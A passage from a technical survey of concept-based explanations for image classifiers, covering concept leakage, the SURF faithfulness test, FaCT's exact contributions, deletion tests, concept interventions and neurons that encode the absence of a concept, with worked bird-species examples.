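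If the concept list is incomplete, binary models lose accuracy because they cannot make up for the missing concepts through leakage. To compensate, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed binary variables that the model learns for itself. When part of the concept list was removed, the side channel restored the accuracy that the jointly trained model had gained through leakage. The user can switch off the side channel to get a prediction based only on the named concepts, but accuracy is then lower.

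However, an unnamed score does not automatically capture the information that the named scores miss. In the three-property experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled score to a jointly trained model, but it did not reliably capture the missing property, and the two named scores continued to leak. Havasi and colleagues avoid this leakage in their side-channel model by training the named concepts only on their own labels.

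Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous scores but penalize information beyond the concept. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty pulls every score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If yellow-footed birds of species A and B had scores of 3.2 and 2.8 before the noise, the noisy score would identify the species correctly only 58% of the time, close to guessing. The same penalty would pull NOT items towards a single value. But it relies on the concept labels, so it reproduces the labels' errors about hidden parts.

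### Can leakage be useful?

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts from labels. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should not always remove it, contrary to the common view. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model whose list lacks "scales" cannot reliably recognise reptiles without some substitute. On CUB, reducing the number of concepts hurt accuracy most in the models that limit leakage.

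Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds correctly when a person corrects its concepts. To encourage this, training should also penalise class errors made when all the concepts have their true values. Another argument is that removing leakage does not complete an incomplete list of concepts, so even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions.

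This is a good defence of leaky models as tools that people can use and correct. It is less convincing for a signed list, because a model can respond well to corrections while its "yellow feet" score still carries information that the name does not describe. With a side channel, which Espinosa Zarlenga also counts as leakage, a designer can at least show that information separately, like the unnamed remainder in the living-room example.

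Designers can also use leakage to improve the concept list. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing predictions from exact scores with predictions from binary ones. If the exact scores do much better, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse, and experts can replace them or split them into more specific ones.

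## Do the listed concepts account for the decision?

Most published explanations name five or ten concepts and combine the others into a single bar or line. Even if every listed name is accurate, the evidence that decided the prediction may come from the combined concepts.

How much of a decision a short list of concepts explains depends mainly on how sparse the model's final layer is. In the ImageNet models of Oikarinen and colleagues, the five largest contributions often explained 60% to 70% of a decision when the final layer was sparse, but only a few per cent when it was dense. The top concepts were often similar in both versions, so a reader who sees only five names can't tell which kind of model produced them.

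The lists that Srivastava and colleagues printed for three bird photographs allow the same calculation for other models:

| Model and photograph | Five listed concepts | All other concepts | Total | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free, painted bunting | 7.10 | 4.22 | 11.32 | 63% |
| Label-free, bird with a spotted breast | 7.18 | 5.12 | 12.30 | 58% |
| Label-free, mostly yellow bird | 5.50 | 5.53 | 11.03 | 50% |
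| LM4CV, painted bunting | 298.73 | −34.89 | 263.84 | 113% |
| LaBo, painted bunting | 0.10 | 41.25 | 41.35 | 0.2% |

Srivastava and colleagues put LaBo's usual share even lower, at under 0.01%, so they left the model out of their comparison with human raters.

These percentages have a weakness, which is that they exceed 100% when the remainder is negative, because the listed concepts then add up to more than the total. LM4CV's two lists for the same photograph reach 113% and 165%.

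Concepts that cover a high share of a class's score may also fail to explain the decision, because the prediction depends on the class's lead over other classes. In the earlier poodle example, the dense model gave the class a score of 25.29 and a probability of 96.3%. If one other class had held the remaining 3.7%, its score would have been only ln(0.963 ÷ 0.037) = 3.3 points lower. A list could then cover 85% of the poodle's score and still leave out everything that separated the two classes.

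### The pruning test on CUB

Srivastava and colleagues tested more directly whether five concepts per class are enough. In each model's final layer, they kept each bird species' five largest weights by absolute value and set the others to zero. They then counted how often the pruned model's prediction differed from the original model's.

| Model | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.12% |
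| Label-free | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

On the 5,790 test photographs, 0.12% would be about seven birds and 49.21% about 2,850.

VLG-CBM's result comes almost entirely from how it was built. The researchers had already limited it to an average of five non-zero weights per species (an NEC of 5). Most species have close to five and a few have more, so the test removed only the weights beyond five in those few. The researchers did not limit the other three models this way. A Label-free model with 30 weights per species loses 25 of them in this test, and a dense model loses nearly all.

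Any model with exactly five weights per species would pass the test perfectly. The test therefore supports limiting the number of weights, but it provides no evidence that VLG-CBM's concepts are better.

The test also ranks concepts by weight, while the charts rank them by contribution to one image. Suppose a woodpecker photograph scores +0.2 on a concept with a weight of 0.9 and +4 on a concept with a weight of 0.3. The contributions are +0.18 and +1.2, so the chart ranks the second concept higher, but the pruning test would delete it first. A pruned model scores a species using the same five concepts for every photograph, whereas a chart selects its concepts separately for each one.

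So the 49.21% doesn't measure how often the Label-free model's charts mislead readers. A closer test of the charts would keep the five largest contributions to every class for each photograph. That test would discard smaller terms and so probably change fewer predictions.

### Sets of concepts that settle the prediction

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard than a percentage. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other concepts take. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts where changing their values is enough to change the prediction. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that neither works if any concept is left out.

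Take the woodpecker and the house finch with their earlier intercepts and weights, but with yes-or-no scores for just two concepts.

| Red head | Rosy breast | Woodpecker | House finch | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.7 | Woodpecker |
| No | No | 0.1 | 0 | Woodpecker |
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 | 1.5 | House finch |
| No | Yes | −0.5 | 0.8 | House finch |

For a bird with a red head and no rosy breast, the absence of a rosy breast is enough to guarantee the prediction, but the red head is not. That absence is therefore the whole abductive explanation, and it is also the contrastive one. A list of contributions would give the woodpecker +0.9 for its red head and 0 for the rosy breast, because an absent concept has a value of 0 here.

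The drawback is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of concepts. With 211 yes-or-no concepts and five of them fixed, the others have about 10⁶² possible combinations. If the final layer is linear, a program can avoid trying them all by giving each free concept the value that most favours a rival and checking whether the rival wins. There is no such general shortcut for non-linear layers.

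### Concepts extracted from a finished network

A bottleneck model computes its class scores from the concepts on its list. But when researchers extract concepts from an ordinary network after training, they have to check whether those concepts account for its output, because the network never uses them as separate numbers.

Most extraction methods start with the network's activations for many images or image fragments and look for directions that recur. ICE uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations into parts that can only be added. CRAFT applies the same technique repeatedly to divide concepts into sub-concepts. ConceptSHAP looks for directions that preserve the network's accuracy and divides the credit among them with Shapley values. Sparse autoencoders learn many patterns, each of which is rarely active. The user sees example images for each concept and a number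 for its importance to the class.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose a test called SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness). It rebuilds the network's class scores from the explanation alone:

rebuilt class score = intercept + sum of (importance for the class × concept score)

This is the sum that a reader would do in their head to get from the explanation to the prediction. SURF then compares the rebuilt scores with the network's own scores for every class, and does the same for the probabilities. The probability error is

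½ × sum of |original probability − rebuilt probability| over all classes

If the network gives three classes 80%, 15% and 5%, and the rebuilt probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the error is ½ × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30, which means 30% of the probability is on the wrong classes. The error is 0 for a perfect match and can't exceed 1.

Earlier tests were more lenient. ICE's test reconstructs the activations from the concept scores and runs the network's final layer on the reconstruction, without using the importance numbers. ConceptSHAP's test trains an extra neural network with about a million parameters to reconstruct the activations, so a good result might be due to that network, which the user never sees.

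### The randomisation check

Nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, so Kumar and Ahuja compared the tests on artificial explanations whose order of faithfulness was known in advance. The most faithful one used the final layer's own weights, with one concept per class. They then replaced the importance numbers with random ones, and then the concept directions too. With a sound test, the error should grow at each step. The table shows the probability error for a ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals, averaged over ten runs.

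| Explanation | SURF | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance numbers | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance numbers and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. ICE's test does not use importance numbers, so it could not detect random ones. ConceptSHAP's test rated the completely random explanation best.

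SURF was guaranteed a perfect result in the first row because its sum has the same form as the final layer. The check still exposes serious defects in the other two tests, but it is weaker evidence that SURF ranks real explanations correctly.

It also shows that matching the network's top class is a poor standard, because scores rebuilt with random importance numbers still matched it for 97.5% of images.

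### Which extracted explanations add up?

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven published methods, each with five concepts per class. Of the three not yet mentioned, CDISCO finds directions with singular value decomposition, MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD extends MCD with a program that outlines objects in the image.

| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Rank correlation of classes |
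|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |

The last column compares how the rebuilt and original scores rank the classes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With ICE, the top class is nearly always the same, but the order of the other classes is close to random. Its concepts could help explain why the network predicted a piano, but they would be a poor guide to why it scored the piano above a particular other class.

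Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. Part of the probability error may come from the scale of the importance numbers. CRAFT measures a concept's importance by how much the output varies when the concept varies, and its designers did not intend those numbers as multipliers in a sum. If all the rebuilt scores are too small, softmax spreads the probability almost evenly, and the error is large even when the right class scores highest. CRAFT's results fit this pattern, since it usually gives the right class the highest score but its error is about the same as the completely random explanation's. But rescaling all the scores together would not change their order, so it could not improve CRAFT's rank correlation of 0.068.

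Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the errors. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but the sum also has to produce a low score for that class on all other images. Second, some methods, such as MCD, match the network's score only by adding a remainder that has no interpretation. SURF leaves this remainder out because the user never sees it.

As the number of concepts grew, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and both eventually levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four methods barely improved or got worse.

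The sparse autoencoder's lead also depends on the network and the measure. It had the lowest probability error on two other networks, InceptionV3 (0.226) and VGG11 (0.567), but it matched the network's top class for 72.0% and 62.4% of images, compared with 89.1% and 83.3% for MCD. In a task of estimating people's ages from photographs, the ages rebuilt from its concepts differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, while the network's own estimates were wrong by 5.14 years.

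SURF works only for the final layer, where the network's computation is linear. In earlier layers, the concepts pass through non-linear steps before they affect the class scores, and a fixed sum cannot reproduce those steps.

### Exact sums in a non-linear network

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, obtain contributions from earlier layers that add up exactly. To do this, they change the network itself.

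They start with a network made of B-cos layers. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. A B-cos unit has no constant, and its weights have a total length of 1. It computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, and cos(w, x) measures how closely the two point in the same direction. B is a fixed number that controls how much the unit favours inputs aligned with its weights.

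Suppose B is 2 and a unit has two inputs: a red head, with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.8, and spotted wings, with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.6. Then w · x is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4. The input vector has a length of 5, so the cosine is 1.4 ÷ 5 = 0.28, and the output is 1.4 × 0.28 = 0.392.

For this image, the unit does the same as a linear unit with weights of 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.224 and 0.28 × −0.6 = −0.168. The contributions are

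red head: 0.224 × 4 = +0.896

spotted wings: −0.168 × 3 = −0.504

and they add up to 0.392. Another image would have another cosine and therefore other weights. A stack of such layers also reduces to one set of weights for each image, because multiplying linear steps together gives another linear step. Without constants, nothing is left over.

Next, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer. At each location in the image, the autoencoder computes activations for 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, keeps the largest ones (usually 16 or 32) and sets the others to zero. It reconstructs the layer's activations from the concepts it kept. They also remove the constants from the autoencoder, because a constant would add a term that belongs to no concept.

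The rest of the network receives only this reconstruction. Whatever the autoencoder fails to capture is lost and can't influence the prediction. The class score is therefore a sum over concepts:

class score = sum of (weight for this image × activation) over all concepts and locations

The same method traces each concept's activation back to the pixels, or to simpler concepts in an earlier layer. In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

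The activations can't fall below zero, but the weights can, so a contribution can be negative, as with the spotted wings. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give some of their percentages as shares of the total positive contribution, which leaves out any evidence against the class. Like other models with non-negative scores, this one has no NOT items.

All classes share the same concepts, so the classes can be compared. When a model misclassified a basketball scene as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs counted towards both classes, while two others each counted towards only one. CRAFT, which finds concepts separately for each class, found two similar floor concepts but did not link them.

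### What the exact sum costs

The explanation applies to the network with the autoencoder, whose predictions can differ from those of the original B-cos network. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than 3% for every layer and network type the researchers chose. On CUB, it fell by less than 1% in the later layers. The autoencoder added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

Because there are no constants, a few concepts in some layers were active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activations, which every reconstruction needs. If so, they act much like an intercept. Their contributions belong in the sum, but they don't help explain what was special about one image.

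### The dispute over deletion tests

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a deletion test to check the contributions they assigned to concepts. They set concepts to zero one after another, from most to least important, and recorded how quickly the class score and the accuracy fell. A steeper fall suggests that the ranking identified the concepts that mattered. On 400 ImageNet photographs, they compared their contributions with two older measures of importance, one based on gradients and the other a version of CRAFT's measure. Their ranking gave the steepest fall, especially in earlier layers.

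CRAFT's measure estimates importance by switching off random combinations of concepts. The comparison with it is not quite even, because with thousands of concepts the researchers could run only 4 sets of combinations instead of CRAFT's 32. Even 4 sets took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable and refuse to use them. They object that nobody knows how to delete a concept properly. Setting it to zero may leave traces of it elsewhere or damage other concepts. The test can also put the network in a state that no real image would produce, where its output may say little about its normal behaviour. And the methods they reviewed delete concepts in different ways, so their results are not comparable:

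| Method | How its designers delete a concept |
|---|---|
| ACE, an early method that groups image fragments | Paint its pixels grey |
| MCD | Fill in its pixels from the surroundings |
| HU-MCD | Mask its pixels so that the network ignores them |
| CDISCO | Paint its pixels grey, or set the related weights in the network to zero |
| CRAFT | Set its score to zero |

The choice of test can change the ranking of methods. Using a deletion test, HU-MCD's designers reported that their method was more faithful than MCD. Under SURF, HU-MCD ranked above MCD only for small numbers of concepts and below it for larger numbers.

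The first objection is weaker against FaCT than against methods that extract concepts from a finished network. FaCT's later layers receive only the concepts, so setting a concept to zero removes everything it passed on. Zero is also a normal value, because most concepts are inactive at any given location. However, a related concept may still carry some of the same information.

The second objection does apply to FaCT, as the concepts that are active in every image show. Deleting these concepts caused a very sharp fall in accuracy, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took as a sign that their ranking was faithful. But no real image lacks these concepts, so the fall may partly reflect how the network behaves in a state it never normally enters. When the researchers repeated the test but kept these concepts in place, the sharp fall disappeared. Their ranking still did better than the others,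 which is more convincing evidence that it is faithful.

SURF could not replace the deletion test here, because FaCT's contributions add up to the class score by construction and a test of the sum would always give a perfect result. The deletion test measures whether the size of a contribution predicts the effect of removing the concept. In a linear layer, the contribution equals that effect if the reference point is zero, but in a non-linear network the two can differ.

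Researchers still use deletion tests. *ConEx* (2026), a method that finds and names concepts automatically, reports a deletion test and an insertion test, which adds concepts instead of removing them.

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) trained a linear classifier on the features of each of several image networks, then gave it features reconstructed from concepts the networks share. With only the ten most important shared concepts, the classifier made the same prediction as with all of them for 62% to 88% of images, depending on the network. Without those ten, it still made the same prediction for 26% to 48%. Ten concepts are therefore often enough to produce the prediction, but for many images the remaining concepts are also enough.

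Zhu and Luo also measured the change in the class score as a share of the full score, and some results fell outside 0 to 1. Evidence against the class can cause this. If the ten concepts contribute +8 and all the others −2, the full score is 6. Keeping only the ten raises the score to 8, and removing them lowers it to −2, a fall of about 1.33 times the full score.

The test measures how well ten concepts account for the classifier's predictions on fully reconstructed features. The reconstruction captures about 60% of the variation in the original features, so the test doesn't show how well the concepts account for predictions made from the originals.

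### One score, several exact sums

An exact sum does not establish that the contributions in it are the right ones, because a non-linear network usually allows more than one. The B-cos unit with an output of 0.392 has at least three:

| Method | Red head | Spotted wings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for this image × activation | +0.896 | −0.504 | 0.392 |
| Rate of change × activation | +1.541 | −1.149 | 0.392 |
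| Shapley value, with unknown concepts set to zero | +2.016 | −1.624 | 0.392 |

FaCT uses the first method. The second multiplies each activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Its results also sum exactly to the output, because doubling both activations doubles the output. In a linear unit, all three methods would give the same numbers.

FaCT's method has the advantage that it uses the weights the network applied to this image. But those weights depend on the activations, so they change when a concept is removed. The spotted wings' contribution of −0.504 suggests that the output would rise to 0.896 without them. But removing them would also raise the cosine from 0.28 to 0.8, so the output would be 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56.

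The sum is also exact even if no one can tell what the concepts are. FaCT's concepts are unnamed, and when Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a CLIP-based program to label six of them, one label was "flexible". They acknowledge that some concepts are hard to interpret and leave open whether a model without such concepts could be equally accurate.

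## Does adding or removing a concept change the prediction as the explanation implies?

A signed list suggests how the prediction would change if a concept changed. If a missing rosy breast adds 0.9 to the woodpecker's score, a rosier breast should lower that score. Researchers can test this by changing the concept score, the picture or the network's internal activations, and the three tests can give different results.

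### Changing a concept score

Oikarinen and colleagues corrected one of their ImageNet model's mistakes by changing a single concept score. The model had classified a picture of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat, and had given the concept "a hat" a normalised score of 2.70. When they set that score to 0, the prediction changed to "strainer".

This confirms the arithmetic of the final layer. Setting the score to 0 subtracts 2.70 times the concept's weight for each class from that class's score, so anyone with the weights could calculate the new prediction without running the model. The test would also succeed if the concept's name were a random string.

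It doesn't show what in the picture produced the 2.70. The cause could have been the strainer's rounded shape, something in the background or a flaw in the detector. A score of 0 means an average amount of "hat" for the training set, which is not quite the same as no hat.

A change to the picture can affect many concept scores at once:

change in class score = sum of (concept weight × change in that concept's score)

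Suppose someone paints the woodpecker's breast pink, and the rosy-breast score rises from −1.5 to +1.0. Because that concept has a weight of −0.6, the change lowers the class score by 1.5. But if the red-head detector also responds to the bird's overall colour, its score might rise from 2.0 to 2.6, which adds 0.54 to the class score. The class score then falls by only 0.96. The list describes the final layer correctly, but a reader who used it to predict the effect of the paint would overestimate the fall by more than half.

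### Changing the weights

The hat was a case of a wrong concept score. Oikarinen and colleagues also looked for mistakes where the concept scores seemed right but the weights were wrong. In one, the model mistook a hamper for a shopping basket. Its highest-scoring concepts for the picture included "a basket", "a rope" and "made of rope or string". Hampers are more often woven than shopping baskets, so the researchers chose "made of rope or string", raised its weight for "hamper" and lowered its weight for "shopping basket" by the same amount:

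change in each weight = (lead of the wrong class + desired margin) ÷ (2 × concept score)

Suppose the wrong class leads by 0.8, the desired margin is 0.2 and the concept score is 2.5. The change is then (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.2. Multiplied by the concept score, this adds 0.5 points to the right class and subtracts 0.5 from the wrong class, so the right class now leads by 0.2.

Five such edits changed 10 of the model's 4.5 million weights, of which 34,550 were non-zero. They corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and introduced 17 new errors, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Accuracy on the 500 images of the ten affected classes rose by 4.2 percentage points. The researchers appear to have selected edits that helped on these images, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

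The edits are slightly better evidence for the concept names than the hat is. The algebra guarantees a correction only for the picture used to calculate the edit. Correcting other pictures required the concept score to separate the two classes in those pictures too, although the score could do that for a reason unrelated to rope or string.

### Interventions in ordinary networks

An ordinary network has no concept scores to overwrite. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a probe to read concepts from the network's activations, then changes the activations so that the probe's output matches the corrected concepts. The rest of the network then runs as usual on the changed activations. Simple algebra can't determine the effect on the prediction, because the network may not use what the probe detects.

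The paper defines a network's "intervenability" as how effective such corrections are. It finds that networks trained without concept labels can respond to corrections, given a small labelled validation set, and that fine-tuning for intervenability makes the corrections more effective. On chest X-rays, the networks did not respond usefully without this fine-tuning. The choice of probe and other settings affected the results, so a failed correction does not prove that the network does not use a concept.

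These corrections apply to one image at a time. In *Intervening in Black Box* (2025), Xiong, Dong and colleagues changed the network itself. They first found classes that the network often confused and trained a linear concept model to imitate the network's scores for those classes. Next, they identified concepts that tended to lower the score of the correct class or raise the score of a wrong one, and set the corresponding weights to zero. Finally, they trained the original network to imitate the edited concept model on the confused classes and the network's own earlier predictions on the rest.

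Accuracy rose in every comparison they report, by up to 2.64 percentage points. They also repeated the procedure with randomly chosen concepts on three datasets:

| Network and images | Original | Harmful concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28% | 95.36% | 94.72% |
| NFResNet50, CUB | 62.41% | 62.67% | 62.51% |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63% | 64.94% | 64.75% |
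| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24% | 98.20% | 97.81% |
| ViT-Small, CUB | 74.75% | 75.39% | 75.23% |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88% | 70.94% | 69.97% |

The average gain was 0.72 points after removing the selected concepts and 0.30 after removing random ones. About two fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on the choice of concepts. The extra training on validation images is a likely reason.

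One of their examples also shows that removing a concept can be useful even when its name is inaccurate. The network confused sword lilies with bougainvilleas, and one of the concepts they removed was "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". Neither flower has a spadix, which is the fleshy spike of plants such as arums. Yet the importance of the related visual pattern fell from 0.11 to 0.05, and the network classified the flower correctly.

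### Neurons that encode an absence

Hesse and colleagues study what happens inside a network when a concept is added to the picture. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if

activation with the concept in the image < activation without it

This definition is causal, so a neuron that is inactive in pictures with rosy breasts qualifies only if adding a rosy breast lowers its activation. Whether a neuron qualifies also depends on the rest of the picture, so the same neuron can encode an absence in one image and not in another. An output that gives a class score also counts as a neuron.

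They prove by construction that networks can contain such neurons. The neuron needs a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation. Suppose a neuron computes

max(0, 1.0 × red head − 0.8 × rosy breast)

where both inputs are zero when the feature is missing. A bird with a red-head activation of 2 and no rosy breast gives 2.0. If the rosy-breast activation rises to 2, the output falls to 0.4. Without the red head, the output would be 0 whether or not the breast was rosy, so the neuron could not signal the absence. The positive source can also be a constant or an average over the previous layer.

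Some neurons in fruit flies respond to rightward motion and are less active when there is also leftward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the fly can tell it from something that only moves to the right. Hesse and colleagues built a small network that works the same way, with a weight of +1 for one direction and −1 for the other.

### Why a map of one picture misses the absence

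An attribution map divides a neuron's activation among the parts of the picture. For the bird with no rosy breast, the red head receives 1.0 × 2 = 2.0 and the breast receives −0.8 × 0 = 0. These add up to the neuron's activation, but the map doesn't show that a rosy breast would have cut it to 0.4. The usual pictures of what a neuron detects also fail to show what suppresses it, because they show the inputs that activate it most, and those contain as little as possible of anything that suppresses it.

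Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, non-target attribution, maps the score of one class on pictures of other classes. On a house finch with a rosy-breast activation of 2, the map for the neuron above would give the breast −0.8 × 2 = −1.6. The second is to find what suppresses a neuron by searching for inputs that minimise its activation, measured before the step that replaces negative values with zero.

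Neither calculation is new. Some attacks on image classifiers compute how pixels influence a class other than the predicted one, and researchers had already produced pictures that minimise a neuron's activation. Hesse and colleagues' contribution is to use both calculations alongside the standard methods to find absences.

The researchers tested both remedies on a small network trained to decide whether a picture contained a green pixel. Each picture also had 8 to 12 pixels in other colours, whose number did not depend on the class. The output for "no green pixel" had learned a positive connection to red and blue and a negative one to green. Its average activation fell from 0.22 on pictures without a green pixel to −0.11 after the researchers added one.

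A standard attribution map for this output highlighted only the red and blue pixels, which supplied the positive activation. The non-target map gave the green pixel a negative value, and the least activating patch contained green. A third method, which looks for a patch that changes the prediction when swapped between two pictures, also found the green pixel. But it could not show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both.

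The remedies also revealed that red and blue pixels lowered the output for "green pixel", even though they were equally common in both classes.

### Suppressing patches in ImageNet networks

For larger networks, Hesse and colleagues selected the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier. A channel is a neuron repeated across the picture. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image. The table shows the average activation over all channels for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

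| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

A random patch lowered VGG19's activation by 0.30, and a least activating patch lowered it by 2.04, so the larger drop comes mostly from what the patch shows rather than the damage to the picture. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer.

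These counts show that suppression is common, but they don't show that each channel encodes the absence of something we can name. The researchers searched the whole validation set for the patches that activated each channel least. Some of the drop may also not affect the class score. Larger patches pushed the averages for both convolutional networks below zero, so the measurements include negative values that a later step can replace with zero.

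Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on predictions. For each image that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the image's border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches.

Most of this effect probably comes from what the patches add. A patch that suppresses a setter channel may show a spaniel, which is positive evidence for "spaniel". Capping every neuron's activation at its original value rules this out. With this cap, the least activating patches changed 8.2% of predictions and random patches changed 3.5%. This is the best evidence that suppression alone can change an ImageNet prediction. The test uses only one channel per image, so the full effect could be larger.

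They also compared their patches with Mu and Andreas's earlier method, which describes neurons with logical formulas, some containing NOT. Patches showing the concepts after NOT reduced activation no more than random patches did (2.51 and 2.53 in VGG19). In those formulas, NOT means that the neuron's active regions don't overlap with the concept, which is different from the concept suppressing the neuron.

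The suppressing patches often came from similar classes. For example, features of Leonbergers, a dog breed, suppressed a channel that responded to Border collies. This fits the idea that networks use the absence of features to tell similar classes apart. However, the researchers picked three of each channel's eight patches by hand to make the pattern easier to see, and the full sets for two of the channels contained several unrelated concepts.

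### A bias that depends on an absence

In a well-known collection of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions but not malignant ones, so a network can learn that a patch means "benign". The usual remedy is to penalise the network during training if its attribution map for the correct class highlights the patch.

Hesse and colleagues argue that this leaves half of the bias in place. The network may stop treating the patch as evidence for "benign" but still treat its absence as evidence for "malignant". They therefore added a second penalty, for attribution to the patch in the map for "malignant":

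total penalty = classification error + λ × (patch attribution for "benign" + patch attribution for "malignant")

Researchers inserted artificial patches into every benign training image. They then tested the networks on three versions of the test images, one with patches only on benign lesions (as in training), one with no patches, and one with patches only on malignant lesions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two classes.

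| Training | Same bias | No patches | Reversed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Both penalties | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

On images without patches, the network trained with both penalties scored 0.81, the same as one trained on unbiased images. Judging by the last column, the method seems to remove only part of the bias, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that it does so successfully. The network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and 43% of those with one, up from 17% with the usual penalty.

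The second penalty also raised accuracy under reversed bias from 0.46 to 0.64 when only half of the training images had the bias. In a vision transformer, the gain was smaller, from 0.56 to 0.60. In the main experiment, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by testing on unbiased images, which may not be available in practice. The method also requires the locations of the patches.

### Limits of the two remedies

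Non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation needed for training in the two-class skin-lesion experiment, and the computation grows with the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Hesse and colleagues suggest finding the least activating patches first, then computing maps only for the pictures that contain them. In a test with ten such pictures per channel, the average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random pictures. The high value for random pictures suggests that the maps are noisy, that suppressing features are common, or both.

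A negative value on a map proves that the neuron encodes an absence only if replacing the highlighted area with something neutral raises the activation. As a check, the researchers in the green-pixel and skin-lesion experiments added the concept to pictures that lacked it, and the activation fell as expected.

The definition assumes that a concept can be added while everything else stays the same. In a photograph, adding a pink breast means removing a white one, so a drop in the woodpecker's score could come from the added pink or the lost white. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that interventions in natural images can only approximate the definition. They tested only image classification and mostly treated single neurons as if each stood for one concept, although the definition also works for directions in the network's internal space.

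### Pertinent negatives

Earlier research looks for the smallest addition that would change the prediction for one image. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows the term "pertinent negative" from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, a doctor will probably diagnose flu, so sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives.

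The term "pertinent negative" is easy to misread on a signed chart because it means an absence that supports the prediction, like the woodpecker's missing rosy breast (+0.9). Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish it from a negatively relevant feature, which is present in the picture and counts against the prediction, like the spotted wings (−0.2). They argue that people who ask why an input belongs to a class mainly want evidence in favour of it, including absences.

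Their method searches for a set of additions, δ, that minimises

c × (lead of the original class over its closest rival) + β × Σ|δ| + Σδ² + γ × (distance from a realistic image)

The first term falls until another class outscores the original one by a chosen margin. The next two terms keep the additions few and small, as the elastic-net penalty does for concept weights. The last term penalizes unrealistic images, which a network trained to reconstruct normal images reconstructs poorly. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5.

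Concept scores can also be used to find the pertinent negative, the smallest single addition that could change the prediction. The woodpecker leads the house finch by 2.35 points, and each standard deviation of "rosy breast" reduces the lead by 1.4, so an increase of 1.68 standard deviations would tie the scores. Spotted wings would need an increase of 4.7 standard deviations, and a redder head would only extend the lead. The rosy breast is therefore the pertinent negative.

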